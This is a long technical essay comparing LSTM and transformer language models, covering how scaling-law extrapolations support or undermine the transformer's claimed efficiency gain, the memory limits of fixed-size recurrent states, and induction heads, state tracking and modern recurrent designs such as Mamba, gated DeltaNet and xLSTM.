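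Sanderson and colleagues are more useful on the question of slope. They divide improvements into compute-independent ones, which help about equally at every budget, and compute-dependent ones, which help mainly at large budgets. They put the transformer in the compute-dependent group, citing Droppo and Elibol, and suggest that the cost of comparing every token with every other makes it impractical for small budgets. (Their own experiments used only transformers, so they couldn't test this.)

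According to the operation counts in Droppo and Elibol's paper, a transformer layer of width u processing a recording of n slices uses about 2 × n × u multiplications per slice for attention's comparisons and about 12 × u² for the rest of the layer. On a five-second recording, the comparisons make up 39 percent of the arithmetic in a two-layer network of width 128 and 11 percent in an eleven-layer network of width 704. Attention therefore takes a larger share of the arithmetic in small transformers, but removing a 39 percent overhead completely would improve efficiency by a factor of only 1.6, far too little to explain multipliers in the hundreds.

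### How far the lines have to stretch

By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, the largest LSTM run by Gundlach and colleagues used about 10^17 FLOP and the largest transformer run about 2 × 10^17. The LSTM's fitted curve reaches a loss of 4.4 only at about 8 × 10^17 FLOP. The multiplier of 29 therefore depends on extrapolating that curve to about eight times the compute of the largest LSTM run.

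The figures for real budgets require far more extrapolation. At a multiplier of 77, a transformer trained with 2 × 10^18 FLOP corresponds to an LSTM trained with 1.5 × 10^20, about 1,500 times the compute of the largest LSTM run. For 2023, the corresponding LSTM would use about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, or 35 million times the largest run. The transformer's line needs less extrapolation. Other groups have trained transformers at such budgets and found that the loss keeps falling smoothly, but nobody in these studies trained an LSTM with close to that much compute.

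Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, made the same objection in its newsletter, saying the earlier version of the paper was "heroically extrapolating out five orders of magnitude". The newsletter's author suspects that the finding of a growing gain might itself depend on the scale examined. After talking to Hans Gundlach, he attributed the small scale of the experiments to a shortage of compute, so the team was probably well aware of the problem.

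Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the slopes matter by widening or narrowing the difference between the exponents by 25 percent. When they held the loss at 10^16 FLOP at its measured value, the total gain by 2023 ranged from 485 to 35,860, around a central value of 3,360. When they held no measured loss fixed, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The first range is fairer because the second contradicts losses they had measured, but even the first spans a factor of 74. The statistical uncertainty in the fitted exponents is much smaller, about 0.001 for the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues expect the larger errors to come from tuning and the choice of data.

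If LSTMs and transformers diverged as slowly on text as they did on speech, the transformer's compute savings would grow from 7-fold at 10^16 FLOP to about 29-fold at 10^20, instead of about 93-fold. Both savings are large, but only the 93-fold one makes the transformer appear to account for most of a decade's progress.

That share also depends on what Gundlach and colleagues counted. They relied on earlier papers for mixture of experts, and they left out better training data and improvements in the later training that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. Epoch AI's author thinks better data may account for the bulk of recent progress. His best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, well above the 2.23 times a year in the earlier version of the paper. He also points out that models improved over the past year without much growth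 in training compute, and a gain that depends on compute can't explain that. The 72 percent is therefore a share of only the improvements the team could account for, and the transformer's share of all progress is probably smaller.

### What the LSTM was missing

A poorly trained LSTM would exaggerate the gap even at the sizes tested. Gundlach and colleagues took more care over this than most, but one of their own checks shows how much a single setting can matter. They had followed a recommendation from Melis and colleagues to use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to stop it from memorizing a small collection of texts. In a 3.3-million-parameter LSTM trained on plentiful web text, removing dropout lowered the loss from 6.5 to 5.9. On the LSTM's fitted curve, that improvement is equivalent to using about eight times as much compute, which is as large as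 the whole measured difference between an LSTM and a modern transformer at that scale. They corrected this setting, but another poorly chosen one may remain.

One possible explanation is the length of the training signal. The LSTM read passages of 128 tokens, but its training signal was cut off after traveling back 32 tokens, again following the 2017 recipe. The state could carry information further, but training never directly rewarded the network for storing information that would be useful 50 tokens later. The transformer's training signal covered the whole passage.

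The LSTM's shape also affects the measured slope. The vocabulary had 50,257 tokens, so at the largest width of 384 the embedding table alone held 19.3 million parameters, while the recurrent layer held about 1.2 million. The network also uses this table to score possible next tokens, so roughly 94 percent of the largest LSTM's arithmetic went into scoring the vocabulary. The proportion was even higher at smaller widths. In the largest transformer, more than half of the parameters were in its layers. The measured slope for LSTMs therefore mostly reflects a widening embedding table attached to a small recurrent layer. A large LSTM would have most of its parameters in recurrent layers, and it could scale better or worse than these did.

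A second layer at that width would have added only about 6 percent to the parameters, so it's surprising that it made the LSTM worse. This suggests that the stack was hard to train. Droppo and Elibol gave their LSTMs residual connections and normalization, and Google's best recurrent translator also had both. Gundlach and colleagues describe theirs as a plain LSTM, and they deliberately excluded redesigned versions such as xLSTM, a 2024 attempt to revive the architecture. That is reasonable for measuring what researchers gained by leaving the old LSTM behind, but it makes the result a poor guide to recurrent networks in general.

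The largest omission is attention, which predates the 2017 paper and may account for much of the gap. RNMT+, the recurrent translator with attention, matched a transformer while using slightly fewer operations, and its French training run took more than 10^19 FLOP. At that budget, the curves for web text would put a plain LSTM about 50 times behind. Translation is a different task because it uses single sentences instead of running text, and RNMT+ had many layers and careful tuning. Still, RNMT+ was recurrent and did not show a gap of that size.

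Results from machine translation also give some evidence against a difference in slope. According to a reader's notes on *Data scaling laws in NMT* (Bansal et al., 2022), switching between LSTM and transformer changed a model's effective capacity but not the exponent for training data. Gundlach and colleagues describe the recurrent models in that comparison as mixtures of LSTM and transformer, so these models too used more than recurrence.

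The two results can both be true, because compute has to pay for parameters as well as data. In the form of scaling law that the Chinchilla paper used, loss falls with parameters to one power and with data to another. If those powers are α and β, the exponent for compute is

`α × β / (α + β)`

With Chinchilla's exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data, this gives a compute exponent of 0.154. If an LSTM had the same data exponent but a parameter exponent of only 0.2, its compute exponent would fall to 0.117. Additional parameters would help it less, though additional tokens would help just as much. An LSTM could behave this way if adding width did little to help it use distant words, but Bansal and colleagues' result doesn't establish that.

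However, several choices in the comparison favoured the LSTM. The passages were only 128 tokens long, so it had little to remember, and Kaplan and colleagues found that its main weakness was in longer texts. Counting FLOP also leaves out the time that an LSTM leaves a chip idle. Using an LSTM without attention was historically fair, because the 2017 recipe was among the best for language modelling at the time and published attempts to add attention to such models had gained little. The plain LSTM is therefore a suitable baseline for measuring what the field gained by switching to transformers, though not for isolating what removing recurrence added once attention existed.

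Kaplan and colleagues found that LSTMs predict early tokens as well as transformers of equal size do, which is hard to reconcile with a test on 128-token passages that favours the transformer by a factor of 8 to 29 in compute. The shallow scaling exponents explain some of the conflict, since a factor of 8 in compute corresponds to a difference of only about 18 percent in the transformer's reducible loss. Different ways of counting parameters explain some more. The most likely remaining explanation is that the LSTMs in Kaplan's study were better than the one-layer baseline in the 128-token test. If so, part of the measured multiplier is due to the weakness of that baseline.

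### A steeper curve, on thin evidence

The evidence favours a steeper curve for the transformer over a constant gain. Both groups that fitted exponents against compute found a larger one for the transformer, on sound and on text, with different measures of loss and different LSTMs. In speech, the LSTM did better at small sizes, which would be hard to reconcile with a constant gain for the transformer. Kaplan and colleagues' results also suggest why the gap should grow, since larger transformers got more out of the later tokens in a passage, where LSTMs did badly. The historical data are compatible with either a constant gain or changing exponents.

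The multiplier's rate of growth is much less certain. Taken at face value, the experiments show it growing by a factor of 1.4 to 1.9 for each tenfold increase in compute, and the higher figure comes from a one-layer LSTM without attention. A multiplier of 5 to 10 over a plain LSTM at around 10^16 FLOP is a fair reading of the small experiments on text, and several dozen is plausible at 2017 compute budgets. The figure of 352 for 2023 assumes that both trend lines stay straight over many orders of magnitude, and the experiments give little reason to be confident that the LSTM's does.

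Neither set of fitted curves shows a plateau. Droppo and Elibol found the same floor for both designs, as Gundlach and colleagues did on text. But a shared fitted floor is weak evidence when the models are still far above it. On its fitted curve, the best LSTM run on text has a loss of about 4.8, compared with a floor of 1.9. Neither team used long documents, where a fixed-size state is most likely to fall short.

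A university laboratory could afford to test the slope directly. The test would involve training LSTMs with and without attention, several layers deep and carefully tuned, at compute budgets up to about 10^20 FLOP. A transformer run of that size takes one chip about three days at 400 trillion operations per second, and an LSTM run would take longer. The results would replace a thousandfold extrapolation with a measurement at about the budgets where the transformer took over from the LSTM.

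## Looking back at earlier text: what a fixed-size memory cannot do

The scaling curves showed no plateau in the LSTM's average loss, but a plateau is provable for one kind of task. A network with a fixed-size state can't repeat a random text that carries more information than the state can hold, however much compute went into training the network. A transformer doesn't have this limit because its store of keys and values grows with the text. This is the strongest argument that the two designs differ in kind, though much of it rests on attention, which LSTMs could also have.

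### Counting bits

A state of b bits can take at most 2^b different values. If a network ends up in the same state after reading two different texts, it will produce the same output for both, so it must get at least one of them wrong. With a vocabulary of D tokens, there are D^L possible texts of L tokens. Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, turn this into a limit on how often a network can repeat a random text without error:

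`chance of a perfect copy ≤ 2^b / D^L`

An LSTM of width 256 stores 512 numbers in its state, or 16,384 bits if each number has 32. A token drawn at random from a vocabulary of 50,257 carries 15.6 bits, so the state has room for about 1,049 tokens. A random text of 1,060 tokens exceeds that capacity by 170 bits, so the chance of a perfect copy is at most 1 in 2^170. This limit holds however the network computes its updates, so extra parameters don't help unless they enlarge the state.

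Real text is more predictable than random tokens, so it takes fewer bits to store. At a loss of 1.9, the estimated minimum for web text, each token carries only 2.7 bits, and the same state could hold about 6,000 tokens. That would require compressing the text perfectly and using every bit of the state, which no trained network comes close to doing.

The transformer avoids the limits of a fixed-size memory, but it uses a lot of memory to do so. A model with the dimensions of the largest GPT-2 stores 153,600 numbers per token. At 16 bits each, 10,000 tokens take about 3 gigabytes, while the token IDs alone would fit in a 20-kilobyte file.

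Jelassi and colleagues also proved that a two-layer transformer can copy very long texts. To choose the next token, it finds where the last n tokens occurred in the original and outputs the token that followed them. This fails only if the same run of n tokens occurs twice. For a random text of L tokens, each drawn from D possibilities, the chance of such a repeat is below L²/D^n. For a string of 1,000 random letters, the bound is about 8 percent with runs of five letters and 1 in 200,000 with runs of eight.

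### What networks learn to copy

Jelassi and colleagues trained networks to repeat random strings of letters, because a proof about ideal weights doesn't show what training will find. They used transformers and Mamba networks of about 160 million parameters, and an LSTM of about 40 million, the largest LSTM they managed to train. Mamba, from 2023, is a recurrent network with updates simple enough to train in parallel. On strings of up to 300 letters, the transformers needed a hundredth as many examples as the best recurrent network, and the LSTM did not learn the task at all.

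The LSTM failed because it didn't learn during training to store the string, even though it had enough space. A random string of 300 letters contains about 1,400 bits, which would fit in 45 numbers, and an LSTM with 40 million parameters carries more than 4,000 numbers from step to step.

The team trained networks on strings of up to 50 letters and tested them on longer ones. The accuracy of both recurrent networks fell to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded 50 letters. The transformers' accuracy fell more gradually, at a rate that depended on how they encoded position. The best version, which restricted some heads to the last few tokens and gave the others no position information, copied strings of 1,000 letters almost perfectly. A transformer with rotary encoding, a common modern scheme, did far worse, so attention alone doesn't ensure that a network learns the general method.

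Recurrent networks did much better when they were given the search target before the text. In one test, the network received a string, then a short sequence from it, and had to output the letters that followed that sequence in the string. The recurrent networks failed on strings much longer than those in training. When the short sequence came first, they succeeded at every length tested and beat some of the transformers, because they could discard everything that didn't match.

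The gap also appears in language models trained on ordinary text. Jelassi and colleagues compared Mamba models with Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same data. At equal size, the Mamba models generally had slightly lower loss. But when the prompt contained a phone book with 70 or more entries, a Pythia model with 410 million parameters looked up numbers more accurately than a Mamba model with 2.8 billion.

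### A few tokens account for most of the gap

In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) measured how much recall matters in ordinary text. They trained 17 language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Some used attention, and most of the others used gated convolutions, which mix information from earlier tokens through learned filters and multiplications. They picked out the tokens that a model could predict by recalling a pair of adjacent tokens from earlier in the text. If "Tim Rice" has appeared once, the "Rice" in a second "Tim Rice" counts. They left out pairs that occurred more than 1,250 times in the training text, because a model might have memorized those.

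Such tokens made up 6.4 percent of the text but accounted for 82 percent of the average gap in quality between gated convolutions and attention. One of the rivals, RWKV, is usually classed as a recurrent network, and its losses show how this can happen:

| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 360 million parameters | 2.25 | 0.69 | 2.36 |
| RWKV, 351 million parameters | 2.28 | 1.34 | 2.35 |

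RWKV's loss was 0.65 higher than the transformer's on recall tokens, which were 6.4 percent of the total, and marginally lower on the rest. Recall tokens therefore added about 0.04 to RWKV's average loss, more than the whole gap of 0.03. This fits Kaplan and colleagues' finding that LSTMs fall behind only on later tokens, where there is more earlier text to recall.

Even with 1.4 billion parameters, a gated convolution called Hyena predicted recall tokens worse than a transformer with 70 million. But Arora and colleagues didn't test an LSTM, and the 82 percent may not apply to one, because an LSTM's gates depend on its input, while the filters in these convolutions are fixed after training.

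### Why reasoning in writing doesn't restore lost text

A model can often solve a harder problem by writing out intermediate steps before it answers, a technique known as chain of thought. *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)* (Wen, Dang and Lyu, 2024) proved that this can't make up for a state that is too small. Suppose Anna feeds a text into a recurrent network and gives Ben only the final state. Ben can ask which token was at position 412, then go back to the same state and ask about position 413. If the network always answers correctly, Ben can recover the entire text this way, so the state must have contained all of it. This is true however much the network writes before each answer, because everything it writes comes from that state and Ben's question.

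The same limit applies to some problems that don't look like retrieval, such as deciding whether a network of points and lines is a tree, where exactly one route connects any two points. Wen and colleagues trained small models on this task with 16, 32 and 64 points. When the models wrote out intermediate steps, Mamba's accuracy fell sharply as the number of points grew, while the transformer remained much more accurate. Adding one transformer layer to Mamba raised its accuracy to the transformer's level.

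They also tested three models of about 1.3 billion parameters on questions that require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. The models were a transformer and two models trained to imitate it, a Mamba model and a hybrid with four attention layers. All three could answer the 350 chosen questions when given only the two relevant paragraphs. As they mixed in irrelevant paragraphs at random, up to a total of eight, Mamba's accuracy fell the most and the hybrid did much better. When the relevant paragraphs always came last, accuracy held steady for all three models, so the length of the prompt did not cause the drop.

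Later research broadly confirms the weakness, but much of it attributes the problem to how networks use their state rather than to the state's size. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) reports that Gated DeltaNet, a recent fixed-state design, fails a recall test on long texts even though a small state would suffice in principle. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) reports that transformers and Mamba-style models learn the same two-stage retrieval method. They first condense each segment, such as an answer option, into one token, and later pick out the segment they need. The Mamba-style models do this less sharply, but they can evidently learn it without attention.

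*What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) makes the stronger claim that the recurrent state doesn't work as a searchable memory at all. In the experiment, hybrid models read a text, then had either the attention layers' stored keys and values or the recurrent state erased before being asked a question. The experiment is weak evidence about purely recurrent networks, because attention can handle retrieval in a hybrid, so training puts little pressure on the recurrent layers to learn it.

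### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes how transformers continue a repeated pattern. Suppose "Mrs Dursley" appeared earlier in a text and the model has just read "Mrs" again. An attention head in an early layer has already copied information about each token to the position after it, so the position of "Dursley" also records that "Mrs" came before. A head in a later layer, the induction head, searches for positions where the recorded previous token matches the current one. It finds "Dursley" and makes that word more likely to come next. The method works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training. But in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, a model with induction heads was worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had always preceded "Dursley" until then.

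Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic studied 34 transformers during training. In models with at least two layers, induction heads formed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. At the same time, the models became much better at using earlier text. The difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, then stayed there. One-layer models never showed this abrupt improvement, because the circuit needs one head to use another's output. But when the researchers changed the design so that each key could include information from the previous token, one-layer models showed it too.

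Removing induction heads from small transformers without feed-forward units eliminated almost all of the benefit these models got from earlier text. Olsson and colleagues had only correlational evidence for large models, and they hypothesized more broadly that induction heads might explain most learning from the prompt.

That hypothesis has not held up well for learning a task from examples in the prompt. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, giving each ten worked examples of a task and then a new case. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which encode what the task is, such as giving the opposite of a word. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads, as long as the strongest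 function-vector heads stayed intact. Disabling the function-vector heads clearly reduced accuracy.

Much of the disagreement arises because researchers are measuring two separate abilities, predicting text better later in a passage and learning from examples. Yin and Steinhardt found that in most of the larger models, induction heads mattered more for predicting later text, while function-vector heads mattered more for learning from examples. They also saw many induction heads turn into function-vector heads during training, and they speculate that the simpler induction mechanism helps the network learn the more complex function-vector one.

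Copying still depends on induction heads. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) disabled the heads that copy individual tokens and found that models paraphrased text they would otherwise have copied word for word. A second group of heads, which copy whole words as units of meaning, handled tasks such as translating single words. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on artificial token sequences after they lost their induction heads.

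Engineers can also build in the copying mechanism. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes 1.7-billion-parameter models with a dedicated copying component. On sequences of 128 tokens, they had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in standard models, and copied better than the standard models did.

### Following a sequence of swaps

Transformers have a weakness that is nearly the opposite of the recurrent network's. If five balls numbered 1 to 5 start in order, and we swap the balls in positions 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 4 and 2, the order becomes 3, 4, 5, 2, 1. A recurrent network can handle any number of swaps by storing the current order and updating it after each one. This takes seven bits of memory, because there are only 120 possible orders.

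A transformer stores every swap but has a fixed number of layers in which to combine them. It could merge the swaps in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. That takes ten rounds for 1,000 swaps and twenty for a million, so a long enough list needs more rounds than the transformer has layers. Some problems allow a shortcut. To tell whether a light is on, a network only has to count the flips of the switch and check whether the total is odd. Counting doesn't work for swaps because their order matters.

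*The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) explains that no transformer of fixed depth can solve the swap problem for lists of every length. This relies on a widely believed but unproven conjecture in complexity theory, that some problems solvable in a slowly growing number of parallel rounds can't be solved in a fixed number. The argument needs at least five objects. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) notes that any other state-tracking problem in the same class can be converted into the swap problem. Merrill and colleagues give a chess version, in which a model must work out the final position from a list of moves that name only the starting and ending squares.

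They also trained networks on sequences of rearrangements of five objects and recorded the smallest number of layers that gave over 90 percent accuracy. A classical recurrent network needed one layer at every length tested, while transformers and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences got longer. Mamba is less recurrent than it looks because it multiplies each entry of its state by a factor that doesn't depend on the rest of the state. This makes parallel training easy but prevents Mamba from following the rearrangements.

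So giving up the LSTM's step-by-step computation had a real drawback, but not every network that trains in parallel shares it. Merrill and colleagues built a network in which the input determines the whole matrix used for each update. It learned the swaps with one layer and can still be trained in parallel, though they left open whether it would work in a large language model.

A transformer can get around its limit by writing the new order of the balls after each swap, so that each step requires only the latest order and the next swap. The text then serves the same purpose as the recurrent network's state. Tracking 1,000 swaps this way requires generating at least 5,000 tokens, one at a time. Running the same layers repeatedly before each token is a partial alternative, but *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) argues that this still doesn't allow a model to track changes indefinitely.

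The recurrent network's limit is therefore more serious than the transformer's. Wen and colleagues proved that a transformer that writes out its steps can do anything a small recurrent network can, though the number of parameters it needs depends on how complicated one update of that network is. A recurrent network with a small state can't do everything a transformer can, even if it writes out its steps, because writing them doesn't recover the text it has lost.

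### How much of this is due to the transformer?

A large enough state removes the counting limit for any given length of text, and the size required is reasonable. Ten thousand random tokens fit in about 4,900 32-bit numbers. A single LSTM layer of width 2,440 can hold that many and has about 48 million parameters. For a million tokens, a single layer would need nearly 500 billion parameters, but a hundred layers of width 2,440 would hold the same amount with 5 billion. These figures assume perfect storage, and researchers have had trouble training even much smaller LSTMs. Still, the figures suggest that raw capacity was not the main obstacle.

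Newer designs also get more storage from their parameters. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) reports that Mamba has much better recall than earlier fixed-state models because its updates depend on the input. *KDA+* (2026) lists other remedies, including wider states, states that grow with the logarithm of the text's length, and storage outside the network. The last two give up the fixed-size state, as attention does.

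The simplest remedy is to add attention to a recurrent network. Wen and colleagues proved that one attention layer is enough for all the retrieval tasks they studied. Arora and colleagues added a way to look up repeated pairs to fewer than 10 percent of the layers, which closed more than 80 percent of the gap on recall tokens. Their best hybrids closed 97.4 percent of the gap to attention. The provable difference is between a memory that grows with the text and one that doesn't. Cheng, Dong and Lapata's 2016 LSTM already had a growing memory, as the transformer does, because it kept the states from all earlier words.

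An LSTM might be well suited to forming an induction head. Its state at each position already contains information about the previous token, so one attention layer on top could do the search. The one-layer transformers whose keys included the previous token suggest that this would work. But when Daniluk and colleagues added attention to an LSTM language model in 2017, the model mostly looked back about five words. It may have had too little training. Induction heads took at least 2.5 billion tokens to form in Anthropic's transformers, while WikiText-103, a standard dataset for language models at the time, has about 100 million. If so, LSTMs with attention could have learned to look much further back, but only with far more training, which recurrence made slow.

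## Recurrent, hybrid and convolutional models that rival the transformer

The LSTM had to process training text one token at a time, and its state was small for its number of parameters. Newer recurrent networks have largely removed both limits. In published tests, the best of them predict text about as well as a transformer for the same training compute, and several of the strongest openly released models of 2026 use recurrent layers with a few attention layers in between. These results make it harder to argue that only a transformer could have worked this well, but the rivals came years after the transformer and borrow heavily from it.

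### Recurrence that trains in parallel

An LSTM has to run in order because its gates depend on its previous hidden state. Most newer designs compute the gates from the layer's input alone, which makes every gate in the text available from the start. They also remove the squashing functions from the path that the state takes. For a single number in the state, the update becomes

`c_t = a_t × c_(t−1) + b_t`

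where a_t and b_t depend on the input but not on the state. This makes the update linear in the state, and two linear updates can be merged into one. Suppose one token halves the state and adds 1, and the next token halves it and adds 2. Together they turn c into 0.5 × (0.5c + 1) + 2 = 0.25c + 2.5, which is again a multiplication and an addition. In general, a₁ and b₁ followed by a₂ and b₂ have the same effect as a single update with

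`a = a₁ × a₂` and `b = a₂ × b₁ + b₂`

A GPU can therefore merge tokens 1 and 2 while it merges tokens 3 and 4, then merge the results, and so on. This procedure, called a parallel scan, takes about ten rounds for 1,024 tokens instead of 1,024 steps. A GPU can't merge two LSTM updates this way, because the second one's gates depend on the result of the first. The quasi-recurrent network of 2016 computed its gates in advance, but it still ran the remaining loop one token at a time.

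When the trained network generates text, it goes back to updating its state one token at a time, and each token takes the same amount of computation however long the text is.

### A larger state, and how to overwrite it

Many of the newer networks store their state as a matrix instead of a list of numbers, as in Schmidhuber's fast weights and linear attention. This lets a layer hold a larger state with fewer parameters. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI in which each recurrent layer has 30 heads, each with a matrix of 192 by 96 numbers. The layer's state therefore holds about 553,000 numbers. An LSTM layer would need about 610 billion parameters to hold as many.

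Plain linear attention adds each new value to the matrix and never removes anything, so old and new facts pile up under the same key. The recurrent layers in Olmo Hybrid use a better rule, the gated delta rule:

`S_t = α_t S_(t−1) (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) + v_t k_tᵀ`

`y_t = S_t q_t`

S is the state, k, v and q are the key, value and query, y is the head's output, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. The network scales each key to length 1. The number α_t, between 0 and 1, fades the whole state, like an LSTM's forget gate. The number β_t, also between 0 and 1, sets how much to erase of what the state holds under the current key. (Many versions also multiply the new value by β_t, a factor that counts here as part of v_t.)

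Suppose a network reads that Anna lives in Prague, and later that she has moved to Vienna. Let the key for Anna be (0.6, 0.8), the value for Prague (5, 0) and the value for Vienna (0, 5). After the first statement, S has the rows (3, 4) and (0, 0). A query equal to Anna's key retrieves 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5 from the first row and 0 from the second, which together give (5, 0), the value for Prague. If the network just added the second statement to S, both rows would be (3, 4), and the same query would retrieve (5, 5), the sum of the values for the two cities.

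With α and β both at 1, the gated delta rule first removes what the state holds under Anna's key, which here leaves only zeros. It then adds Vienna, so the rows become (0, 0) and (3, 4), and the query retrieves (0, 5). Any fact stored under a key at right angles to Anna's, such as (0.8, −0.6), would have stayed unchanged. Keys that partly overlap still interfere, so the usual limits on recall from a fixed-size state apply.

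Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber brought the erasing step into linear attention in 2021. Songlin Yang, Jan Kautz and Ali Hatamizadeh combined it with fading in the gated DeltaNet, published in December 2024. The rule is more complicated than a single multiplication and addition, but it is still linear in S because α, β, k and v all come from the input. Merging whole matrices pair by pair would be slow, so the software splits the text into blocks and handles each with the large matrix multiplications that GPUs do best.

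Olmo Hybrid also doubles β, so that the rule can reverse part of the state as well as erase it. With a key of (1, −1)/√2 and full strength, the matrix I − 2kkᵀ swaps two entries of the state. A layer can use this to follow a long series of swaps, a task at which a transformer of fixed depth fails. Merrill and colleagues trained small networks to read lines of code that swapped five variables and then report one variable's value. The recurrent network with doubled β was nearly perfect at every length they tested. Without the doubling, its accuracy after 128 updates was 22 percent, hardly better than guessing among five answers.

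### Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM

The main designs differ mostly in what a new token does to the old state. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) sorts linear-attention variants into those that fade the state at a fixed rate, those whose rate depends on the input, and those that use delta-rule updates. The better-known recurrent models fit the same scheme:

| Design | What a new token does to the old state |
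|---|---|
| Linear attention | Adds to it without removing anything |
| RWKV, first version | Fades each number at a rate fixed after training |
| Mamba | Fades each number at a rate that depends on the token |
| Mamba-2 and xLSTM's matrix memory | Fade a head's whole matrix by one factor that depends on the token |
| Gated DeltaNet | Fades the whole matrix and erases what it holds under the token's key |

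Albert Gu and Tri Dao based Mamba on state space models, equations that engineers use for systems that change continuously. They let the input control how far the system moves forward at each token. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the fraction of the old value kept at each token as exp(Δ × A), where Δ is the step size for that token and A is learned in training. If A is −1, a step of 0.1 keeps 90 percent of the old value and a step of 2 keeps 14 percent. The network can thus pass over an unimportant word with a tiny step and clear its memory with a large one.

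Mamba-2 uses a simpler fading rule but works on a matrix, which makes it almost the same as linear attention. The weight of an earlier token is the match between its key and the current query, multiplied by all the fading factors since. If the two tokens since then had factors of 0.9 and 0.8, the weight is 72 percent of the match. Researchers working from control theory arrived at nearly the same formula as others working from attention.

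RWKV is an open-source project that has gone through several update rules. Its later versions let the input control the fading, and the seventh, from 2025, uses a relative of the delta rule. xLSTM comes from a group around Sepp Hochreiter, the LSTM's co-inventor. Its matrix memory keeps the LSTM's forget and input gates but computes them from the input:

`C_t = f_t C_(t−1) + i_t v_t k_tᵀ`

The 2024 version could also include a second type of cell, which used its previous output, as an LSTM does, and so had to run one step at a time. The later 7-billion-parameter model has only matrix cells.

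### xLSTM and the transformer at equal compute

The largest comparison of a purely recurrent design with the transformer comes from xLSTM's own developers. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) trained 380 xLSTM models and 292 Llama 2-style transformers on filtered web pages. The models had 80 million to 7 billion parameters and were trained on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. The largest training runs used 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP, nearly a million times the compute of Gundlach and colleagues' largest LSTM run. xLSTM had the lower loss at every compute budget tested.

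xLSTM gained mostly by saving arithmetic. The training passages were 8,192 tokens long, so a transformer spent much of its compute comparing tokens. xLSTM could spend that compute on a larger network. When Beck and colleagues plotted the best models at each budget by size and loss, both kinds fell close to a single line, so a transformer and an xLSTM of the same size were about equally good. Longer passages widened xLSTM's lead, but it was still ahead at 2,048 tokens. It also responded faster. With a prompt of 16,000 tokens, the largest xLSTM took less time per generated token than the smallest transformer.

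xLSTM also nearly eliminated the plain LSTM's shallow scaling slope. With 22 training tokens per parameter, loss fell as compute grew, with an exponent of 0.047 for xLSTM and 0.050 for the transformer. The transformer's exponent was slightly higher at all five token-to-parameter ratios for which the paper reports both models' exponents. If the fits were exact, xLSTM's advantage would shrink by about an eighth with each tenfold increase in compute. The measured difference is too small to support a forecast, but it doesn't suggest that xLSTM would pull further ahead.

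Three of the five authors, including Hochreiter, list an affiliation with NXAI, the company that develops xLSTM. Both kinds of model used a training recipe derived from the one for xLSTM 7B, which may have suited xLSTM better. The transformers don't seem to have been badly trained, though, because the best model size grew with compute at almost exactly the rate that an independent group had measured. A more serious weakness is that the transformers used full attention in every layer. Many current models limit most of their attention layers to nearby tokens, and doing the same here would have saved some of the arithmetic that xLSTM saved.

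The study also measured only loss, which can hide the weakness in recall that fixed-state models usually have.

The Allen Institute has no comparable stake in xLSTM. Its researchers didn't test that design, but they trained other recurrent networks without any attention. They measured how well each model predicted the right answers to test questions, using bits per byte, where lower is better. At about a billion parameters, the gated DeltaNet scored 0.677, the transformer 0.682 and Mamba-2 0.72. A recurrent network with the right update rule can therefore match a transformer on this measure at that size. Beck and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Xuyang Shen and colleagues in which networks without full attention scaled about as well as transformers.

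### Other rivals, in text and images

Comparing architectures at only one size can mislead in either direction. *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Yi Tay and colleagues, 2022) compared ten architectures at many sizes, including the standard transformer, several modified transformers, convolutional networks, and the MLP-Mixer, which combines positions using weights that don't depend on the text. The best architecture changed with scale. The standard transformer often wasn't the best at a given size, but it improved the most reliably as models grew. This is good evidence against the alternatives available in 2022. None of the ten was a modern recurrent network, so the results are weak evidence about Mamba or xLSTM.

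In image recognition, convolutional networks, an older design, have matched transformers. They led the field until about 2020, when transformers that treat patches of an image as tokens began to beat them. Many researchers concluded that convolution was competitive only on small or medium-sized datasets. Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023). They trained convolutional networks called NFNets on about four billion labelled images, using up to 110,000 core-hours on Google's TPU chips. After further training on ImageNet, the field's standard test, the networks matched the published results of transformers trained with similar amounts of computation. The best one classified 90.4 percent of the images correctly.

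Smith and his co-authors, who had helped to develop NFNets, compared them with published transformer results instead of training both kinds of model themselves. Their result still suggests that much of the transformer's reputation in vision came from larger datasets and budgets. The result doesn't carry over to text, where Narang and colleagues found convolution clearly worse than self-attention. Convolution suits images because nearby pixels usually belong together, but related words can be far apart.

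### A few attention layers

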